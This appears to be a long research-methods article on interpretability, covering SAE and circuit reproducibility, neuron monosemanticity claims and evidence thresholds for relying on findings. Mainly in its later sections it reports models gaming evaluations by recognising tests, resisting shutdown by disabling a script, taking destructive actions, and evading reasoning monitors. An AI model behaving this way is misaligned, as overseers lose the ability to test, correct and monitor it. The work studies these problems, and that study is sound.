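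The HYVE system examines one component at a time. Its agent observes the component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the agent decides that the result refutes the proposal, it proposes another role, up to three in all. At the end, it assigns each component one of five general types, such as "aggregator", and describes the component's role and the task.

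| Model running the agent | Component type correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column overstate the agents' ability, because an agent that always chose one particular type would be right for 44 per cent of the components. The description scores are more informative, and they show that even the best agents often gave partly or wholly wrong accounts of what a component does.

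The same model suggested a role, designed the experiment and decided whether the result supported its suggestion, so the test was not independent. An intervention can still produce a result that the model did not predict, and the testing stage did help. Without it, the share of tasks identified correctly fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. But a model with a wrong hypothesis about a component may also design a test that the hypothesis will pass. Human judges rated a sample of the test plans from 0 to 2 on whether they would really test the hypothesis. The average rating was 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen.

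The final scoring was more independent because it compared the agents' answers with the programs behind the networks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini judged the written answers, although both were among the models tested. Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of favouritism by using the lower of the two scores, and human ratings of a sample agreed well with the result.

An agent can also describe the task correctly without learning anything about the circuit. On 31 of the networks, the researchers compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general programming agent running on the same Claude model without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. Both identified the task equally often, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In another 12 it only observed the network, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

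Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They had already worked out the roles of ten components by intervention. Claude described eight of these roles correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 described six correctly, three partly correctly and one wrongly. Gemini, which had the best description and task scores on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component's correlation with the answer as evidence that the component helped produce the answer.

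## Do findings hold across seeds, models and research teams?

Khan and colleagues could grade their agents' descriptions because they had the programs behind the small networks. Nobody has such a program for Llama or Claude, but researchers can repeat the work with something changed and check whether the finding still holds. The smallest change is a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Larger changes are new data, another model, another method and another team. This order is only rough, because each change exposes a different kind of mistake, and a finding can hold after a large change but not after a small one.

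### The same data with a new seed

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new seed changes its starting weights and the order of its training data. The language model and the text stay the same, so a feature that disappears depended partly on chance in the SAE's training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B. SAEs with different seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. ReLU SAEs, an older type that penalises total activation, shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, a newer type that fixes the number of active features.

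A feature reported to represent deception may not appear in an SAE trained with a different seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes this less alarming. The features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstructing the activations or to predictions. They also clustered in small subspaces that reappeared across seeds.

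The subspace can be stable even when the features aren't, because different sets of axes can span the same space. On a flat surface, for example, we can locate any point using two perpendicular axes or the same axes turned by 45 degrees. In four dimensions, we can choose two sets of perpendicular axes so that every axis in one set has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, ignoring sign, with every axis in the other. Comparing these sets axis by axis would show no close match, although both span the same space. The data may determine the subspace but not the axes, in which case the choice of features is unidentifiable.

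In such a case, replication supports the claim that information about deception lies somewhere in a subspace, but not the claim that the model has a single unit for it. This makes the result less helpful to a developer who wants to ablate one feature.

Rerunning with a new seed also can't expose an error that every run shares. The false "chat-only" features in crosscoders came from the training objective, so they came back whenever anyone trained another crosscoder with the same objective.

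### New data

Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs before its features stop changing. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from each of three language models, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By most standard benchmarks, these smaller amounts were enough. The SAEs trained on 25 million activations had nearly as good reconstructions as the reference SAEs, and some of their scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability were higher.

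To see whether the SAEs had learned the same features, the researchers paired each feature with exactly one in the reference to maximize the total cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature has a consistent counterpart if it has the same partner in both pairings, and a strict match if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

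| SAE type | Activations used | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

An SAE can therefore score about as well as the reference while sharing very few of its features in the strict sense. Even when a feature has a consistent counterpart, the two may not have the same meaning. In one weakly aligned pair, the small SAE's feature responded to the word "average" and its counterpart to mathematical formatting. In a moderately aligned pair, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. The features responded to the same thing only in the closely aligned pair, where both responded to comparative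 words such as those followed by "than".

The counts of consistent counterparts may also be inflated. In two of the three published examples, including the one with "average", the two matched features have the same position in their dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some features may be each other's best match only because both still resemble their shared starting weights.

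The strict counts are hard to interpret because the study varies the amount of data but not the seed, so it doesn't show how well two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations would match. If they shared only about 30 per cent of their features, as Paulo and Belrose's did, the BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million would already match the full-data SAE nearly as well as a second full-data SAE would. This would be consistent with the researchers' theorem. They prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it, but only if the training objective has a single best set of features. If it has several, more data can bring both SAEs closer to a best solution without bringing them closer to each other.

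The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. When Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations chosen to differ as much as possible from one another, reconstruction was worse than with randomly chosen activations, but automated interpretability improved in 79 per cent of matched comparisons. For Gemma, the chosen activations were 19 to 29 per cent larger on average than those in ordinary text. An SAE's features can evidently look more interpretable because the SAE was trained on less typical data.

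Training on different data can also reveal something that an earlier search missed. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues tried to reconstruct a known "refusal direction" in a small Qwen chat model from a few SAE features. An SAE trained on chat conversations gave a sparser and more faithful reconstruction than one trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text. A researcher who had only the Pile SAE might have concluded that the model had no compact representation of refusal. Retraining that SAE on the Pile with a new seed would probably not have corrected the mistake, because the Pile contains few conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

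### Circuits on new prompts and in other models

Researchers can resample their prompts to estimate roughly how new data would change a circuit. They draw prompts at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and run the search again. After a hundred repeats, they can report how many of the circuits contain each connection. A connection found in 97 of them deserves more trust than one found in 40.

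*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by Méloux and two colleagues, applies this idea to EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages the gradient. They treat a circuit as an estimate that, like a poll result, should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They resampled the inputs, paraphrased the prompts, changed the method's settings and added noise. The circuits' structure varied a great deal and was sensitive to the settings, which a published diagram of one circuit doesn't show.

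Different connections don't always mean different mechanisms, as Bayat Makou and colleagues showed with their 75 copying circuits. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that did a given job sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes. Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers who get such results should reconsider which level of description they are trying to explain.

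This is encouraging, but finding the same algorithm twice is easier than finding the same connections, because a description such as "some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one" fits many circuits. The Pythia models also share an architecture and training data. Agreement among them can show that an algorithm doesn't depend on model size, but a model from another family, trained on other text, would be a better test of whether it depends on the data.

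### Another method and another team

A new method can expose errors that the old method makes every time, provided the two don't share an assumption. The evidence for rhyme planning comes from two studies, one using a transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the other a natural language autoencoder for Opus 4.6. But both studies came from Anthropic and used the same couplet about a carrot, so their agreement provides little evidence about how often models plan their rhymes.

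A different team can find mistakes that the original researchers would repeat without noticing. Cooney and colleagues, for instance, found the threshold error in the deception probes' code when they repeated the work. Running the same code with new seeds would have reproduced the error.

### A claim awaiting confirmation

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that challenges one of the main reasons for training SAEs. Cammarata, who works at the American AI company Goodfire, helped develop the superposition hypothesis. He now argues that researchers misread the evidence for it, and that they can understand most neurons in modern models directly. He labels the essay a "working hypothesis".

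His alternative explanation for neurons with several meanings is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, the meanings that share a neuron are related, and researchers don't need a second network to separate them.

In a 2020 paper, Cammarata and his co-authors presented a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. This was the original example of superposition. Cammarata writes that he never saw another such circuit, knows of no other published example, and now considers this one ordinary generalisation.

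The best-known neuron with unrelated meanings, also from InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of looking again at the familiar images, wondering for a few seconds what they had in common, and concluding that the neuron detects a V shape.

Those images suggested the explanation, so they can't also test it. People are good at finding something that any two pictures share, so they would probably have found a common feature whether or not the neuron used it. The other reported responses are better evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases help distinguish a response to V shapes from a response to cats and cars, though they would be stronger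 evidence if someone had predicted them before running the images through the network.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, which share a V shape. This claim is weaker than saying that the neuron simply detects V shapes. A researcher could test which claim is right by comparing the neuron's response to cats and cars with its response to other objects that have an equally clear V shape. If cats and cars still activate it more strongly, the shape is only part of the explanation.

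Another example in the essay is more persuasive. A neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters from web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found words containing "pr". The strings could easily have decoded to text without "pr", so this was a real test of the idea that the neuron responded to only one thing.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. The essay's main number for language models is his estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job. He estimates that about 7 per cent have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

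Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. One auditor might count that as a single function with offshoots, and another might count three. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

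News reports and readers have compared the 90 per cent with a figure of 1.7 per cent from 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI and automated labelling could explain very few neurons in GPT-2 XL. As thezvi points out, the two figures aren't directly comparable. The model, the tools and the standard for success have all changed. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, Cammarata's judgement that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Because the model is the same, the rise from 1.7 per cent must come from better tools, a different standard or both. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so almost all of the uncertainty in the 70 per cent comes from how the neurons were judged.

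Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that knowing what a neuron mainly does can't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something unexpected in combination. This concern would remain even if the 90 per cent figure were exactly right.

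### What later studies tested

Goodfire released a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the essay. Most of the model's neurons had either a single group of related functions or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect. An AI agent wrote a description of each neuron it studied, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, as the invented refund-label example showed. A harder test was to write new text from the description alone. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

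Tigges and colleagues also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have unrelated meanings. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so the companion paper adds new tests and a new model, but its team is not independent.

Other researchers have tested related claims:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. Its inputs are unrelated but its output is the same. The words "at once" matter, since a neuron that contributed one concept today and an unrelated one tomorrow would not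 count.
- *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons, which supports Cammarata's view that the second network is often unnecessary. But when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the researchers found three neurons with mixed meanings and none dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did represent red cleanly. They call this preliminary evidence that real polysemanticity exists.
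- *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour within at least one layer. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed on 10.3 per cent of held-out prompts. This supports neurons as useful units for some behaviours, but it leaves nearly 90 per cent of the prompts without such a group.

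The companion paper's measure of sparsity has had the most direct check. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested (320 of 4,096 for each token), set the rest to zero, and found that the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9 per cent.

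In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, still far above the original 7.8 per cent. The largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, though. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, but explaining one of their predictions means reading more neurons. Repeating the test with a new seed or new text would not have revealed that the 7.8 per cent figure was specific to its model.

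None of these studies repeats the audit of Qwen3-32B, so the 90 per cent figure is still unconfirmed. A replication would need a written rule for what counts as one job, a cut-off for weak activations chosen in advance, and judges who were not involved in the first audit.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

Preregistering such a rule would stop the auditors from adjusting it after seeing the results, but it would not show how much the answer would change under another reasonable rule. Neuroscientists measured that kind of uncertainty by giving many teams the same data to analyze.

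In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Every team tested the same nine hypotheses, fixed in advance, about which brain regions responded to possible gains and losses, and reported whether it found a significant effect for each.

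No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported an effect, and on three others only about 6 per cent did. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did, so someone who read only one team's paper could easily have seen the minority answer. Many teams that disagreed had produced similar maps of brain activity at an earlier stage, but reached different conclusions because of later choices, including where to set thresholds. When the organisers combined the maps from all the teams, they found regions of significant agreement.

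Preregistration and many-team studies address separate problems. The hypotheses in this study were fixed before any team began, and the teams still disagreed. Preregistering each team's analysis would have assured readers that nobody had chosen a method to get a preferred result, but the 70 analyses would have been just as different.

Interpretability researchers have begun to adopt preregistration. Several of the 2026 studies described earlier fixed their predictions, thresholds or seeds before the decisive experiment, and some published the predictions that failed. But researchers often keep the plan in their own git repository, whose history they can rewrite, rather than in a public registry, which holds a dated copy that they can't change. Preregistration still seems to be up to individual groups rather than expected by journals or conferences.

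Many-team analysis has not caught on in the same way. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, four teams examined one model, and the BlackboxNLP shared task invited many groups to improve on the same benchmark. Both tested which approaches succeed. A many-team study would measure how widely competent teams' answers differ when nobody knows the right one. Mahale's 7,561 circuits for a single task give some idea of how much they might differ, but one researcher generated them all from a grid of settings, and real teams would choose their own settings.

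Cammarata's sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons would suit such a study. Several teams could receive the same neurons, write their own rules for what counts as one meaning, and judge the neurons separately. If most teams arrived at about 70 per cent, we would learn something about GPT-2 XL, but a range from 20 to 90 per cent would mainly reflect differences in their rules.

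## What should be shown before a finding is relied on?

Organising many teams takes time, and a developer may have to decide sooner whether to act on a finding about a model's internals. Researchers have proposed several standards for what a researcher should show, but how strong the evidence needs to be also depends on how the finding will be used.

### What the proposed standards demand

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report:

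- the question, including the behaviour and inputs under study, the kinds of explanation they allowed, and how they measured error
- the error that remains in the best explanation, since a large one means that none of the allowed explanations fits well
- any rival explanations that the evidence can't exclude
- how much the result varies across seeds, data, checkpoints and analysis choices
- how the finding compares with null models
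- the scope of the claim, such as whether it is descriptive or causal, and what it assumes

For example, a researcher who had tested the two-pathway network only on ordinary inputs would have to report {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} as equally good explanations.

The paper argues that these steps needn't take much compute. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes at most one forward pass, and researchers can reuse saved activations to measure how much a result varies between samples. The argument holds for methods that researchers apply to a finished network, but less so for SAEs, which can take hours to train.

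A weak finding can meet this standard if the researcher is open about its weaknesses. The paper also accepts that a researcher can still choose a question that favours a preferred explanation. Readers would at least see the choice and could treat it as an assumption.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets three conditions for a claim. The claim should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and on inputs unlike the original ones. It should also be predictive, stating what will happen under untried conditions. The paper calls the first two necessary but not sufficient for acting on a claim, because two explanations can meet both and still need different repairs. In its translation example, a developer would want to remove a dependence on profession but might leave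 a direct representation of gender alone.

The paper rates four families of methods against these conditions:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts expert-defined concepts, such as features of a knee X-ray, and then bases its output on them. No family of methods meets all three conditions. These judgements apply to whole families, but a developer has to decide about particular findings. For example, the claim about Haiku's Texas features was clearly falsifiable, even though it came from a relative of the SAE.

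Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* that language models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers could not check such a representation against a label, so the evidence would have to come from experiments. They could search freely for a component and the outcomes it might affect, but would then test the effect on independent data using a fixed protocol. The controls would include matched random directions and checks on fluency and the size of the activations. In an ablation, researchers would have to justify the replacement value, since setting a component to zero may not remove what it represents.

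To measure the strength of the evidence, they propose a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(results | the component has its own effect) ÷ P(results | only context and general disturbance)

The Bayes factor is the ratio from the Dallas example, calculated for a whole set of results. Researchers would specify both statistical models, including their prior assumptions, before evaluating the evidence, and would estimate the effect size separately. A claim can remain improbable despite a high Bayes factor if it came from a large search and started with low odds.

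A component could meet this standard even if nobody knew what it represented. That might be enough for an alarm that reliably goes off before sabotage, although it would be hard to guess when it would stop working.

### Judging methods by their results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, proposes a different test. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress had been disappointing. They now judge a method by its results on a "proxy task", an objective task that tracks progress towards a real goal. One example is finding the hidden objective of a model organism. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only when these fail.

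The team's experience with SAEs explains why. In 2024, they spent much of their time improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features. A better score was hard to interpret because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of data. This prediction turned out to be largely false. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but no longer prioritises them.

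Their main success story comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The result was useful even though the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model.

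Sometimes a developer doesn't need to look inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This supports confusion as the explanation, though a model with a weak preference for finishing its work might also obey a firmer instruction.

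*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also values useful results, but argues that a benchmark without null models or measures of uncertainty can still produce spurious findings. In the Sonnet result, steering could have caused misaligned behaviour just by disturbing the model, and Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. If steering with random directions of the same length raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to 7 per cent, disturbance could account for nearly all of the 8 per cent in the Sonnet result. The number of tests also matters. If the model had misbehaved in 8 of 100 conversations, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 15 per cent.

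Developers still need these checks after comparing a method with a simple baseline. The comparison helps them decide whether a complicated method is worth the effort, but they need a null model to help judge whether the method has found anything that the network learned.

Proxy tasks can also diverge from the goal. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the pragmatic approach, describes this divergence as the approach's main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that researchers who pursue a metric will end up neglecting understanding.

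That objection is too strong if the proxy task itself tests understanding, which the Google DeepMind team explicitly allows. For example, the claim that a single direction controls refusal implies that ablating it will make the model comply with harmful requests. A researcher who tests this does what *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* demands, so the two approaches overlap more than their supporters' disagreements suggest.

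### Leaving exploration free

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers would pursue fewer hunches if they had to run null models and calculate confidence intervals for each one. A false lead at this stage usually wastes only some of the researcher's time.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's team at Anthropic tries many tools on an interesting behaviour until they think they understand it, and finds objective tasks most useful as a final check. The Google DeepMind team limits exploration, ideally to about two weeks, after which the researcher should look for a proxy task that the insight helps with. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to asking for practical results within a fixed period, arguing that Newton and Darwin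 could not have predicted what their theories would lead to.

The Google DeepMind team lets researchers choose the proxy task after they have had the insight. This is reasonable for deciding whether a project is worth another month of work. But the researcher has picked the task because it suits the insight, so a good score on it belongs to the discovery stage. By the standard Pierucci and colleagues propose, researchers would still need to test the finding on independent data before treating it as confirmed.

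### When to act on an unconfirmed finding

Suppose a finding has probability *p* of being true. Acting on it brings a benefit *B* if it is true and a cost *C* if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is positive when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

In an invented example, a search suggests that a certain feature becomes active whenever a model is about to deceive someone. A developer could order extra tests of the model's behaviour in situations where the feature is active. If the finding is false, the tests waste some time (*C* = 1). If it is true, the developer may discover a serious fault early (*B* = 20). The threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent.

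The developer could also release the model because it expects a monitor watching this feature to catch any deception. If the finding is true, the developer gains by releasing the model sooner (*B* = 5). If it is false, the monitor won't work and the model may do great harm (*C* = 100). The threshold is now 100 ÷ 105, or about 95 per cent.

The table applies these numbers to the earlier illustrative search of 32,000 features, with a third confirmation test added.

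| Confirmation tests passed | Probability that the finding is true | Average gain from ordering extra tests | Average gain from relying on it for a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | −0.5 | −97 |
| One | 29% | +5 | −70 |
| Two | 86.5% | +17 | −9 |
| Three | 99% | +20 | +4 |

At these values, a feature that has passed only the first screen doesn't justify even the extra tests. This is no reason to abandon the search, because an automated confirmation test can take far fewer resources than a study of the model's behaviour. If *C* were 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 0.5 per cent. After one confirmation test, the finding justifies the extra study, but even two don't make it strong enough to support the release.

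The developer can also wait. At 86.5 per cent, releasing the model immediately loses 9 on average. If the developer runs a third confirmation test and releases the model only if the finding passes, the average gain is

0.865 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.135 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.8

where 0.8 is the chance that a true finding passes and 0.05 the chance that a false one does. The third test is therefore worth running if it costs less than 2.8.

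These probabilities depend on a guess that 50 of the 32,000 features matter. If 500 did, a finding that had passed two confirmation tests would have a 98.5 per cent chance of being true, which would be enough for the release. The calculation also assumes that the tests don't share an error. In the earlier text-length example, more tests of the same kind could never raise the probability above 20 per cent. That probability would justify further investigation but not a release.

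The strength of evidence needed also depends on which decision the finding would support. Suppose a finding suggests that the model has a hidden objective, and the developer is considering delaying its release. A needless delay would do 5 units of harm, and a justified one would prevent 100. The threshold for delay is then 5 ÷ 105, or about 5 per cent, so a finding with a 29 per cent chance of being true is enough. Evidence of the same quality would be far too weak to justify declaring the model safe.

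These figures are much harder to estimate in practice, but the calculation can still show which estimates matter. If the harm from a failed monitor could be anywhere between 100 and 1,000, the threshold is between 95 and 99.5 per cent, so the developer doesn't need a precise figure to see that 29 per cent is too low.

### When a search finds nothing

A developer may also want to rely on the absence of a finding, for instance when auditors have searched a model for hidden objectives and reported none. The value of this result depends on the search's miss rate, *m*, which is the probability that it finds nothing when the objective exists. Let *q* be the probability of a hidden objective before the search, and *f* the probability that the search reports one when there is none. Then:

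P(hidden objective | nothing found) = (*q* × *m*) ÷ (*q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*))

Suppose that *q* is 10 per cent and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search misses 5 per cent of hidden objectives, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10 to 0.6 per cent. If it misses half of them, the probability falls only to 5.3 per cent.

In one auditing game, an agent with a natural language autoencoder failed to find the model's objective at least 85 per cent of the time. If an audit misses the objective 85 per cent of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability that the objective is present only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. Five such audits would all miss it 44 per cent of the time if their failures were independent. But five runs of the same agent with the same tool probably fail for some of the same reasons, so the true figure is likely to be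 higher.

If the developer doesn't know the miss rate, the probability after the search could be almost anything from 0 to 10 per cent. Researchers can measure miss rates on model organisms, but rates measured on planted traits may not apply to natural ones.

A more selective search also misses more real features. The illustrative search lost almost half of them by the second confirmation test, so a feature's absence from the final list would be only weak evidence that the feature isn't real.

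A miss rate also applies only to what somebody searched for. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods start with a human category, such as deception or refusal, and look for something in the model that matches it. They argue that researchers may keep finding familiar concepts because their methods mainly look for them. They also prove that, if a network's internal states are treated as infinite in number, there are more ways to divide those states than there are finite descriptions. The proof doesn't show whether trained models use any distinction that people can't describe. But it is a reason to read "we found no sign of deception" as a statement about the categories the researchers tested.

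### What developers report

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, which they publish when they release a model. Some also prepare a safety case, an argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic's 2026 cards use a good deal of evidence from inside the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary by an outside writer, describes the methods in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and used gradient attributions to identify features that influenced the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

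Both steps need further checks before anyone relies on a particular feature. Gradient attributions can be very inaccurate estimates of the effect of a direct intervention. A feature labeled "guilt" might also respond to text about somebody else's wrongdoing, and its activity would then be weak evidence about the model's view of its own actions.

Anthropic intervened on Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing its representations of being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the system card's report that this led to modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but the effects on other evaluations were limited. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggested.

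Another explanation in the card is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing this would make the model less cautious in tests without showing how it behaves in real use. thezvi remarks that it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active when real users attempt misuse. Until somebody does this, the result is enough to justify more testing, which requires little evidence, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the model would help with misuse.

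Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 includes a stronger claim. According to Anthropic, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Showing that the concept of transgression was active would not be enough to support this claim. Researchers could compare these cases with ones in which the model performs a permitted action while reading about a forbidden one. The claim affects the choice of remedy, because a model that doesn't know an action is forbidden may need clearer instructions, while one that knows and proceeds anyway has a different problem.

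The source of the corroboration also matters. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique, objects that the models used as evaluators came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions rather than independent confirmation. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

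OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also describes monitoring a model's written reasoning and actions for mistakes and unsafe behaviour. OpenAI uses several layers of protection, such as isolating models from the internet, so that if one fails, another can prevent harm.

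Layers of this kind reduce the harm from relying on a false finding. If the other safeguards reduced *C* in the release example from 100 to 20, the threshold would drop from 95 to 80 per cent, and two confirmation tests would be enough. This works only if the layers don't fail together. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The card also reports more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested, an ability that could weaken the evidence from both monitoring and behavioural tests.

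Google has a similar problem with Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that the model is much more aware of being tested than earlier ones, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Argon can also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If developers can trust behaviour and written reasoning less, they have more need for evidence from activations, but that need doesn't make the evidence more reliable.

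### Who checks the evidence

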